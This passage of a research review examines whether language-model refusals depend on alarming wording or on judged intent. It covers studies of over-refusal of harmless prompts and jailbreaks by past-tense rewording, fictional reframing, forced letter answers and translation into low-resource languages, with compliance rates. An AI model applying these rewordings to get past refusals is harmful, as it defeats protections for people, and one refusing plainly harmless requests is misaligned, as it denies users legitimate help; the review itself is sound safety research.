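This fits the idea that similarity to triggers causes over-refusal, but refusal could also cause the similarity. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a prompt reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so two requests on unrelated subjects could have similar activations there just because the model refuses both. The training run also used α = 1, so it included no harmless examples.

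To reduce over-refusal, Xue and colleagues changed the harmless part of the training data. They replaced the usual choice, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions called Alpaca, with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, each paired with a helpful answer. This puts the triggers into harmless examples, as the 250 extra prompts did in the invented example above. The table shows results for supervised training of the Llama 3 model.

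| Test | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With trigger-based data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat prompts (refusal rate) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics (refusal rate) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries (refusal rate) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench hard subset (refusal rate) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful (harmful-compliance rate) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

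Training on the trigger-based data sharply reduced over-refusal but made the model slightly less safe, and it still refused far more often than it had before safety training. The loss of safety was larger with reinforcement training, where the model complied with 25% of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench with the trigger-based data and 8% with Alpaca. Training on looser paraphrases of the triggers eliminated most of the benefit. With the loosest paraphrases, the model refused 60% of ordinary chat prompts.

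The mathematics result makes the comparison harder to interpret. Xue and colleagues suggest that words such as "inject" and "drop", which are alarming in one context and routine in database work, explain the large gains on technical tests. But school mathematics problems rarely contain such words, and the model trained with Alpaca still refused nearly all of them. Because that model refused almost everything, part of the improvement probably comes from correcting a general training failure rather than from teaching the model to distinguish alarming wording from harmful intent.

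### Scoring a whole vocabulary

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) provides direct evidence about individual words. It studies eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and uses "fear" to mean how far a word pushes a model towards refusal.

They began by finding a direction in the activations that alarming words have in common. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each pair consisting of a harm-related word and a neutral word of similar length. They appended each word to each prompt and recorded the activations just before the model's reply. For prompt p and word pair w, the difference between the harm-word version and the neutral version breaks down as

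D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average difference over all prompts and word pairs, A(p) is the part specific to the prompt, B(w) is the part specific to the word pair, and I(p, w) is the remainder. Subtracting the neutral version removes the effect of adding any word. The shared part μ was about twice as large as the part specific to words, so different alarming words moved the activations in much the same way.

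Adding this direction, μ, to the activations made all eight models refuse more. Subtracting 1.5 times μ undid 41% to 92% of the extra refusals that an inserted word had caused, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

Zhang and colleagues then used the direction to score 71,583 words for one model, Qwen3.5-4B. They appended each word to 48 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that the model tended to refuse, and averaged how far the word moved the activations along μ. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, while words describing a literary tone or style scored lowest. Words that the researchers had expected to lower refusal, such as those suggesting an educational or professional purpose, did not do so.

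To test the scores, they appended 40 words from across the score range to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. Words from the bottom 1% lowered the refusal rate by 17 percentage points, and words from the top 1% raised it by 37. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect was 0.92. For the other seven models, each with its own word scores, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

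Appending a word is a slightly unfair test, however, because it can change what the request seems to be about. A person might also hesitate over a recipe request that ended in a slur. When Qwen3.5-4B refused a harmless prompt with a high-scoring word attached, it treated the word as part of the request 98.6% of the time.

A second validation avoids this problem by keeping the meaning the same. Zhang and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring word in harmless OR-Bench prompts with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusal fell by 5 to 29 points, depending on the model, compared with only 1 to 5 points when they replaced a word with a score near zero. XSTest lacks this comparison, which supports the weak version of the surface-cue account, that wording changes refusal even when the request stays the same. However, this conclusion depends on the synonyms preserving the meaning, which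 language models checked, not people.

A word's score also depends on the prompts used to measure it and on the model. When the researchers scored the vocabulary again using prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the old one, and the word "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th. Scores also differed between models, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after safety training, so they could not determine whether that training created the sensitivity or whether some of it could come from pretraining.

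### Position, topic and persona

Research on prompt injection, a related problem, provides evidence that training does create such sensitivities. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, to make the model abandon its task. Developers can defend against this by fine-tuning models on examples of attacks and ordinary inputs. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 and Mistral models.

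Researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and checked the response to each. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After StruQ training, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1% and 90%. The questions were equally harmless, so their position made the difference. Injected instructions usually come after legitimate ones, so position is informative here, but like a sensitive topic, it is still a surface cue.

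The evidence about single words is weaker than Li and colleagues' summary suggests. They report that trigger words (words common in attacks) raise refusal by 40 to 50 points. Only two guard models showed gaps that large, and those gaps came from comparing different sets of prompts. When the researchers removed the trigger words from the same prompts, one of these models' refusals fell by 30 points and the other's by only 11. Three of the four fine-tuned language models refused 5 to 12 points more of the trigger prompts than the original models did, and the fourth refused slightly fewer.

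Li and colleagues also argue that the defences fail on unfamiliar topics. Llama 3's average accuracy on three academic tests fell from 31.6% to 12.8% after StruQ training. But they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, and the drop may not have come from refusals. The training may instead have damaged the model's reasoning, since its answers also became shorter.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) shows a clearer effect of topic. It tested 16 open models on three harmless classification tasks, using nine phrasings of the instructions and often asking the models to answer as one of 15 personas, or kinds of person. Models refused 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% of requests to rate politeness and 14.7% of requests to rate offensiveness.

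The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing. On the offensiveness task, refusal rates ran from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87% for Llama 2 13B. Later Llama models refused much less, while Gemma 2 refused more than the original Gemma. These large differences on identical requests suggest that over-refusal depends on how developers train their models and is not an unavoidable result of safety training.

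The small effect of phrasing is not evidence against the surface-cue account, because the nine versions differed in sentence structure and answer format, not in how alarming they sounded. The personas are more relevant. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% when the persona was a Black person and 4.2% when it was an able-bodied person, on the same tasks. But some of these refusals may have had little to do with safety. The keyword rule also counted replies in which a model declined because an AI has no personal opinions, and a model might reasonably hesitate to guess what a whole racial group finds offensive.

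### Could a cautious judge of intent make the same errors?

A model could judge intent well and still refuse many harmless requests. Suppose it estimates the probability p that a request is harmful. Let H be the cost of answering a harmful request and B the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B / (B + H)

If answering a harmful request is 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse any request with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. It would therefore refuse requests with a 10% chance of being harmful, even though nine out of ten of them are harmless. Alarming words can legitimately raise the probability that a request is harmful.

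This kind of caution would explain why models that refuse harmful prompts more often in OR-Bench also refuse harmless ones more often, and why a system prompt emphasizing safety increased over-refusal in XSTest. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off on cybersecurity coding tests, where Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues accept that some over-refusal may be worth tolerating if it makes a model much safer.

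Caution is a weaker explanation for refusals of plainly harmless requests. Asking how to kill time at an airport is obviously safe, yet Llama 2 fully or partially refused 80% of XSTest's questions with figures of speech. Current models rarely make that mistake, perhaps because they understand such questions better or because developers have trained on similar ones since XSTest became public in 2023. Most of their remaining errors are on harder prompts, where caution is a more plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues' synonym results still suggest that smaller models respond to cues in the wording, unless the choice between two synonyms reveals something about the user's intent.

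Over-refusal supports only part of the surface-cue account, even when cues clearly cause it. It shows that cues are enough to trigger some refusals, but not that models need them to refuse harmful requests correctly. A model that refused whenever it detected either an alarming word or a harmful aim would do badly on XSTest and OR-Bench, but it would still refuse a harmful request written in neutral language. A model that relied on cues alone would answer that request.

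## Do refusals survive when the same request is reworded?

To test the second prediction, researchers take a harmful request that a model refuses, reword it with fewer surface cues, and check whether the model still refuses. If refusals depend mainly on these cues, many should disappear. In experiments from 2024 to 2026, many did, including in models from the leading developers. These results are evidence that refusals depend on cues only if the reworded version still makes the same request, which is often doubtful.

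### The past-tense study of 2024

In the best-known experiment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed little more than the tense of harmful requests. They took 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten categories of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one up to 20 times as a question about the past.

The table gives harmful-compliance rates for six of the ten models, all released in 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 judged the responses except where the heading names Llama-3.

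| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |

All ten models complied more often when requests were put in the past tense, whichever of the three judges graded the responses. The size of the increase is much less certain. As a judge, Llama-3 70B gave lower compliance rates than GPT-4, probably because its grading instructions counted a response as unsafe only if it contained specific details. Llama-3 8B was the most resistant model, but it was also the only one of these six with a system prompt written to strengthen refusals.

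Counting the best of 20 attempts raises the compliance rate and gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses would flag at least one of 20 safe responses about 18% of the time. But GPT-4o complied with 57% of the requests on the first rewording, so these problems can't explain most of the result.

The later attempts show that requests differ a lot in how much a change of tense affects them. If every request had a 57% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be 0.43²⁰, or about 5 in 100 million, and GPT-4o would almost certainly have answered all 100 requests. It answered 88 and gave no harmful answer to the other 12 in 20 attempts at each. More attempts might have worked on those 12 too, since GPT-4o eventually complied with all 50 requests in a separate set when it received 100 attempts at each.

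How well rewording worked depended partly on the subject. Most models complied almost every time with reworded requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, but less often with those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in these last categories contain more conspicuous words, and that detecting those words is often enough for a correct refusal. They did not test this explanation, which would fit well with the view that models refuse harmful-sounding wording. They also noticed that rewording worked less well when a request was very specific, such as one for a poem with a particular message, than when it called for general knowledge. Harassment and disinformation requests may ask for a particular text more often than hacking requests do, and it is hard to request a particular text by asking about the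 past.

Future-tense rewordings were less effective than past-tense ones for every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harmful requests about future or hypothetical events may be more common in the training data, or that the models may treat historical questions as more innocent.

The future-tense results also suggest that the past tense caused only part of the effect. The rewording also turned instructions into questions, and each request got up to 20 attempts. The future-tense test presumably did the same, and GPT-4o reached 61% there. The past tense itself may therefore account for only the remaining 27 points for GPT-4o, though it accounts for nearly all of the effect for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

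Reasoning before answering did not make OpenAI's o1 models much more resistant to past-tense requests. In summaries of their reasoning, the models acknowledged that such a request might be harmful, but they often answered anyway because the question was historical. A purely lexical explanation does not easily account for this, because the models had apparently noticed the danger. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that many of the answers were too general to be of much use to an attacker, so the 78% in the table overstates the harm.

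### Training the gap away

Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe this is a case of mismatched generalization, in which the examples used in refusal training don't cover past-tense requests. If so, adding past-tense examples to that training should help. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of half the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other half. To limit over-refusal, they mixed in ordinary conversations in different proportions. They measured over-refusal using 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

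| Past-tense refusals in the training mix | Harmful compliance, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests that were not in the new training data, so the model had learned something more general than a list of forbidden questions. It might have learned to recognise harm in historical questions, or to react to a new surface cue, such as a question about the past on a sensitive topic. The rise in over-refusal fits the second possibility, though general caution would also cause it. Harmless questions about the history of crime or war would help to separate these explanations, but the over-refusal test did not focus on them.

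The 2% mix best balanced harmful compliance (24%) against over-refusal (6%). Llama-3 8B had higher rates of both, at 27% and 19%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the balance further.

A larger difficulty is that this repair covers one form of wording, and the study did not test whether it also protected the model against others. Earlier repairs had not carried over to the past tense. One model in the study, R2D2, had been trained to resist prompts that end in a computer-optimised string of characters, yet it complied with 23% of direct requests and 98% of past-tense ones. Similar strings made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with 47% of requests and GPT-4o with only 1%, according to the Llama-3 judge, but GPT-4o was more vulnerable to the past tense. Developers seem to have protected their models against the attack they knew about but not against the past tense, which they had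 not anticipated. If each fix also adds some over-refusal, as this one did, fixing one form after another could make models refuse many more harmless requests.

### Do newer models still respond to tense?

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) is the closest thing to a retest on newer models. Said and Sani wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and election interference, and gave them to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. The table shows harmful-compliance rates for the English versions, calculated from the share of responses that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated safe. Each request had only one wording per tense, so the rates don't depend on repeated attempts.

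| Model | Present tense | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 83% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 85% | 43% |

GPT-5.1 responded safely to 37 of the 60 requests when they were written in the present tense and to 10 when they were written in the past tense. The developers had known about this weakness for more than a year, so either they had not trained against it or the training had not carried over to these requests.

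All three models complied less often with future-tense requests than with present-tense ones, whereas in 2024 the future tense made every model comply more often. In this test, the present-tense requests were often already questions, and no request got 20 attempts. The result supports the suspicion that question phrasing and repeated attempts produced much of the earlier future-tense effect.

The high present-tense compliance rates call for some caution. Claude 4.5 Opus complied with 60% of undisguised requests, while the 2024 models complied with almost none of the JailbreakBench requests. Some of the Nigerian requests concern cheating in exams or tampering with electricity meters. Models may treat these as minor, and in the past tense they resemble questions a teacher or journalist might ask.

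The judge is a smaller worry because it agreed with human experts on 86.7% of 270 responses, and most of its mistakes were harmful answers it missed. In one sample, it rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe, so it may have been lenient towards its own model family. No comparable test of tense appears to exist for the models that leading developers released in 2026.

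### Removing the alarming language

Removing the alarming words from a request tests the surface-cue account more directly than changing its tense, which leaves most of the words in place. Golchin and Wetter (2026) did this in *Intent Laundering*, using requests from the public data sets that researchers commonly use to measure safety. Both work for Labelbox, a company that supplies data to AI developers and so stands to gain if existing data sets look inadequate.

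Golchin and Wetter first examined the data sets. AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests, and its most common phrases concern things like stealing information and not getting caught. The researchers converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests were nearly identical to at least one other, and at 0.99, more than 11% were close to exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

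The mathematics problems are an imperfect comparison because each has its own story, while the harmful requests are mostly short commands. Even so, the duplication means that an AdvBench score counts a few kinds of request many times, so a model that had learned to refuse a few familiar phrases could do very well. Golchin and Wetter also argue that real attackers rarely state their aims so openly. This is plausible, but they do not compare the data sets with actual attempts at misuse.

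The main experiment used the 207 AdvBench requests that remained after near-duplicates were removed. GPT-5.1 rewrote them, replacing alarming words with neutral ones or descriptions and moving each request from the real world into an invented setting. It was instructed to keep the aim and all relevant details.

GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, rating how harmful each one was in relation to the original aim and, separately, how well its details would work in the real world. A rewritten request counted as a success only if its answer was both unsafe and practical, while an original request needed only an unsafe answer. This stricter test for rewritten requests makes the effect that Golchin and Wetter report harder to show.

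| Data set | Original requests | After one rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

These are mean harmful-compliance rates across ten models. On AdvBench, the rate after rewriting ranged from 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro went from 2% to 83%. Golchin and Wetter had designed the rewriting with the other two data sets in mind, but it worked just as well on StrongREJECT. Most of the ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and they ran with little or no extended reasoning. More reasoning might have helped them work out what a rewritten request was for.

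Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming language drives refusals more than malicious intent does. The surface-cue account predicts these results, but because both changes happened together, we can't tell how much of the 84-point rise on AdvBench comes from the words and how much from the invented setting. A fictional frame can lower refusals even when the alarming words remain, because it suggests an innocent purpose and gives the model a creative task. Zhang and colleagues' synonym swaps changed only one word and lowered refusals by no more than 29 points. That study used different models and harmless prompts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that vocabulary may not explain the whole rise.

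### Saying less about the wrongdoing

The requests in these data sets are blatant to begin with. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, studied scientific misconduct, which often resembles ordinary work. Their benchmark describes 270 research situations, each with four requests for help with misconduct, ranging from very open to very covert. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 85% of the most open requests and 33% of the most covert ones.

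Individual models differed widely from these averages. DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 72B each refused fewer than 9% of the most covert requests. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out only 5.9% of all the requests that it classified as misconduct when asked separately, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o. Sensitivity to wording therefore seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains a model, as over-refusal does.

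Meguimtsop and Acuna then changed one feature of each request at a time. Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote 160 requests, and its safeguards blocked another 40. An automatic check kept the 116 rewrites that changed the intended feature and preserved the other important features.

| Change | Requests | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether an act is acceptable instead of asking for help with it | 32 | 52% | 88% |
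| State the facts that the output would hide or misrepresent | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| State what the person has at stake | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Replace an aim of misleading people with one of improving the document | 13 | 44% | 41% |

The largest effect is the least relevant to surface cues, because the rewording changes what is being requested. A researcher who asks whether something is acceptable wants a judgement, so a model that answers "no" has complied. Counting that answer as a refusal makes the model look more careful about the original request, when it was given a different and easier one.

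Stating the hidden facts makes the deception plainer without changing the task, so a model that judges intent well should refuse more often. The 16-point rise in refusals fits this, but it would also appear if the model were merely reacting to incriminating details.

The last row, by contrast, suggests that stated intent matters little. Replacing a dishonest aim with a respectable one lowered refusals by only 3 points, though with 13 requests, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 6. Refusals may also have changed little because the misconduct itself stayed the same, and a sensible model would refuse to help with it whatever reason the person gave.

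*DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write fallacious arguments, such as personal attacks on an opponent, and presented the task in seven ways. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the purpose of the request affected refusals much more than the argument's topic did. Both models refused far less often when the request was presented as coaching than when it was direct, a difference at least as large, on a standard measure of effect size, as a fall from 50% to about 5%. Changing the topic across nine areas moved refusal rates by at most 16 percentage points for Claude and 5 for GPT-5.5.

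*DeflectBench* summarises this as framing dominating content, but "content" here means the topic of the claim under attack, which has little to do with how harmful the request is. The type of fallacy did matter when requests were direct, since Claude refused most personal attacks but accepted requests to change the subject. The experiment shows that an educational purpose can override that distinction, though people will disagree about whether it should.

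### Changing the question format

Developers often measure dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse such questions as often as they refuse the same questions without the options. The study used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and rewrote about 23% of them to make sense without the options.

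The study tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. On open-ended questions, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. When the same questions were multiple-choice, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama usually declined. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the others, so they had the knowledge that they did not give in the open-ended version.

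The requirement to reply with a single letter made the difference. On questions that Llama usually refused but could answer correctly, the probability that its reply began like a refusal was about 0.5 without this requirement and 0.05 with it. Different phrasings of the requirement had the same effect, and Qwen behaved similarly.

The refusals disappeared on the multiple-choice questions, even though those questions contained the same hazardous terms as the open-ended ones, and often more of them in the options. This counts against the idea that alarming words trigger refusal on their own. If refusal responds to cues, the required answer format must be able to cancel their effect.

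Competing objectives may explain this better than missing cues. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama settled on an answer letter partway through its layers, while in the open-ended version the signal for refusing built up gradually. They then switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the choice of letter. The probability of a refusal-like opening rose from about 0.008 to 0.05, and switching off other heads in the same layers made little difference. This is some evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the change did not restore most of the lost refusal in Llama, or any of it in Qwen.

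This is also partly because a one-letter answer is harmless and gives a person much less than a full explanation would, so it may be reasonable to answer the multiple-choice question and still refuse the open-ended one. In safety testing, a multiple-choice score measures what a model knows, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse to explain it.

### Is it still the same request?

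Rewording can change what a person seems to want, and refusals should then change as well. The cautious model described earlier refuses any request with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. Perhaps 30% of direct requests for instructions might come from people with harmful aims, but only 3% of questions about how people did something in the past, because historians, novelists and curious readers also ask those. Rewording the direct requests as historical questions would then cut the model's refusal rate from 100% to 0%, even though it had judged intent as well as the evidence allowed.

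A large fall in refusals doesn't by itself show that a model relies on surface cues. Comparing tenses provides a little more evidence. Said and Sani argue that asking how people made a weapon in 1990 and how they will make one in 2030 could lead to the same misuse, yet models treat the two questions very differently. But questions about the past have more innocent uses than questions about the future, and a model that judges intent well might take that into account.

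But an innocent purpose does not justify every answer. A model can answer a historical question without giving working instructions. If it includes them, anyone who reads the answer has them, however the question was worded. Rewording studies are therefore better evidence that refusal training fails to prevent harmful answers than that it fails to teach models to recognize intent. Even the first conclusion holds only if the answers are usable, which is the hardest thing to establish.

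Golchin and Wetter tried to account for this problem by having their judge, GPT-5.1, also rate whether answers were practical. It rated between 98% and nearly 100% of the unsafe answers as practical, so this test excluded almost nothing. Either the invented settings hardly reduced the value of the answers or the judge was too lenient. GPT-5.1 had also written the requests and had access to the original aim when it graded the answers, so it could have linked them to real-world uses that another reader might miss.

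Human checks only partly settle whether GPT-5.1's verdicts are reliable. On 100 responses, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of three experts 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. But most responses fell into the same category, so a judge that always gave the most common verdict would also have agreed often. The experts agreed with one another only 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality. They would have agreed on practicality just as often if each had called a random 87% of the responses practical. The true harmful-compliance rate after rewriting could therefore be well below 87.54%, though it would have to be far lower to erase the difference from 3.86%.

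Judging whether a model refused is usually easier than judging whether its answer would work, but automatic judges still sometimes disagree. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, pairs of automatic judges agreed on about 97% or more of the verdicts in the main experiment, but on only 85% to 94% in a second run on benchmark items.

The ideal experiment would replace the cues in a harmful request while keeping its real-world setting, its apparent purpose and the content of a good answer. None of the studies above quite does this. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) swaps the order of two options, which changes neither the meaning nor the intent of the request, but its task was harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a sure option and a gamble, and 89% of calls ended in refusal when the gamble came first, compared with 1% when the sure option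 did. These refusals carried a code from a safety filter, so they may not reflect the model's own training, and the two earlier models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, refused none of the calls.

For harmful requests, Meguimtsop and Acuna's rewrites come closest to isolating the effect of wording, since they altered one feature and left the misconduct in place. Apart from the change from a task to a question about acceptability, their effects ranged from 3 to 16 points, far smaller than the rises in the past-tense and data-set studies. Those larger rises probably reflect a mix of lost cues, a more innocent apparent purpose, a competing task and some generous grading, but no experiment has measured how much each contributed. Translation is a useful complement because it replaces almost every word of a request but largely preserves the purpose and the desired answer.

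## Do refusals survive translation and encoding?

Refusals mostly survive translation into languages with plenty of training text, but they often fail in low-resource languages, which have little. Translation is a cleaner test than rewording because it doesn't make a request look more innocent, the way rephrasing it as a historical question does.

Translation leaves some surface cues in place, because an alarming English word becomes an alarming French word and the topic stays the same. But it can show whether refusals depend on the particular English words in the training examples. If they do, refusal rates should fall sharply in every other language. Refusals that depend on alarming meanings, or on harm itself, should persist in any language the model understands well.

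A refusal may also fail in translation even if it doesn't depend on specific wording. The model may understand the language too poorly to detect the harm, or it may detect the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal.

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

The best-known result, now dated, comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023). Yong and colleagues machine-translated the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages, gave them to GPT-4, translated the responses back and labelled each one by hand. The table shows English and seven of the twelve languages.

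| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Mandarin | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

GPT-4 refused as reliably in Italian as in English, so it must have learned more than a list of English terms, even if OpenAI included Italian in its safety training.

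Yong and colleagues' headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered harmfully in at least one of the four low-resource languages. If the results in each language had been independent, the combined rate would have been 84%. The observed rate is close to that, so the failures were spread over most of the requests rather than concentrated in a few that GPT-4 barely recognised as harmful.

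Weak understanding of the language explains some of the lost refusals. In Hmong, GPT-4 refused only 5% of requests, but two thirds of its responses were unclear. Some were nonsense, some misread a key word, and others only identified the language or translated the request. *The Language Barrier* (2024) also reports that harmful requests in low-resource languages draw more harmful and less relevant responses. But weak understanding can't explain the harmful answers in Zulu, because GPT-4 had to understand those requests well enough to answer them. Yong and colleagues see this as mismatched generalization.

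### Does plain translation still work?

Translation alone seems to be much less effective at getting past refusals in the commercial models of 2024 and 2025 than in earlier ones. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven of these newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. For single requests, only DeepSeek-V3's harmful-compliance rate exceeded 10%, reaching 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model's rate was still lowest in English.

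Marx and Dunaiski tested only 47 requests, keeping those whose machine translations came closest to the original when translated back into English. DeepSeek's 17.4% is therefore only about eight requests. The filter may also have favoured short, simple requests, which are easier to translate and perhaps easier to recognise as harmful.

Marx and Dunaiski warn that poor machine translation can make a model look safer than it is, because a garbled request gets an irrelevant answer. Their evidence comes from a separate test with longer conversations, in which native speakers corrected the translations and carried on the conversations themselves. Harmful compliance rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in Xhosa and Zulu. But it also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, so much of the increase may have come from the speakers' skill in conversation. The warning is reasonable,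 but this comparison does not establish how much translation quality matters.

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports a less favourable result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. However, the English requests were blunt, while the others were set in cultural or historical contexts, so the apparent purpose changed along with the language. Each language had only 14 requests. The judge also looked for English refusal phrases, so it could have missed a refusal written in Yoruba.

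### A study of 23 languages

The largest study of the causes is *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), which tested three open models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language. The researchers sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages with more than 1% counted as high-resource, and six with less than 0.1% counted as low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

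| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The averages hide large differences between languages. Llama refused only 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, so the amount of web text in a language is not the only factor. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a harmful request than a harmless one.

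Some of the fall in refusals probably reflects confused responses rather than harmful ones, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant responses as non-refusals. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 92.5% of 600 responses. Most of its errors were answers it counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates in low-resource languages may be slightly lower than the table shows.

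Aziz and colleagues then looked for the harmfulness signal inside the models. They computed a difference-of-means direction from the ten high-resource languages together and scaled it to a vector v of length 1. A request x with activations h(x) then has the harmfulness score

s(x) = h(x) · v

Removing this direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in Qwen and cut them to below 15% in Gemma and Llama. The direction therefore both separates the two kinds of request and affects refusal.

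The same direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, including many where the model rarely refused. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance even in the worst cases. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and Aziz and colleagues argue that this is why they often fell short of the range in which the models refuse.

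### How a lower score loses refusals

An invented example shows how refusals can fall by half while the two kinds of request remain fairly easy to tell apart. Suppose harmfulness scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, harmless requests average 0, and the model refuses anything that scores above 1.8. Harmful requests average 3.0 in a high-resource language and 1.65 in a low-resource one. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

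refusal rate = Φ(mean score − threshold)

AUC = Φ(difference between the means / √2)

| Invented case | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Threshold | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource language | 0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 88% | 4% | 0.98 |
| Low-resource language | 0 | 1.65 | 1.8 | 44% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Low-resource language, lower threshold | 0 | 1.65 | 0.45 | 88% | 33% | 0.88 |
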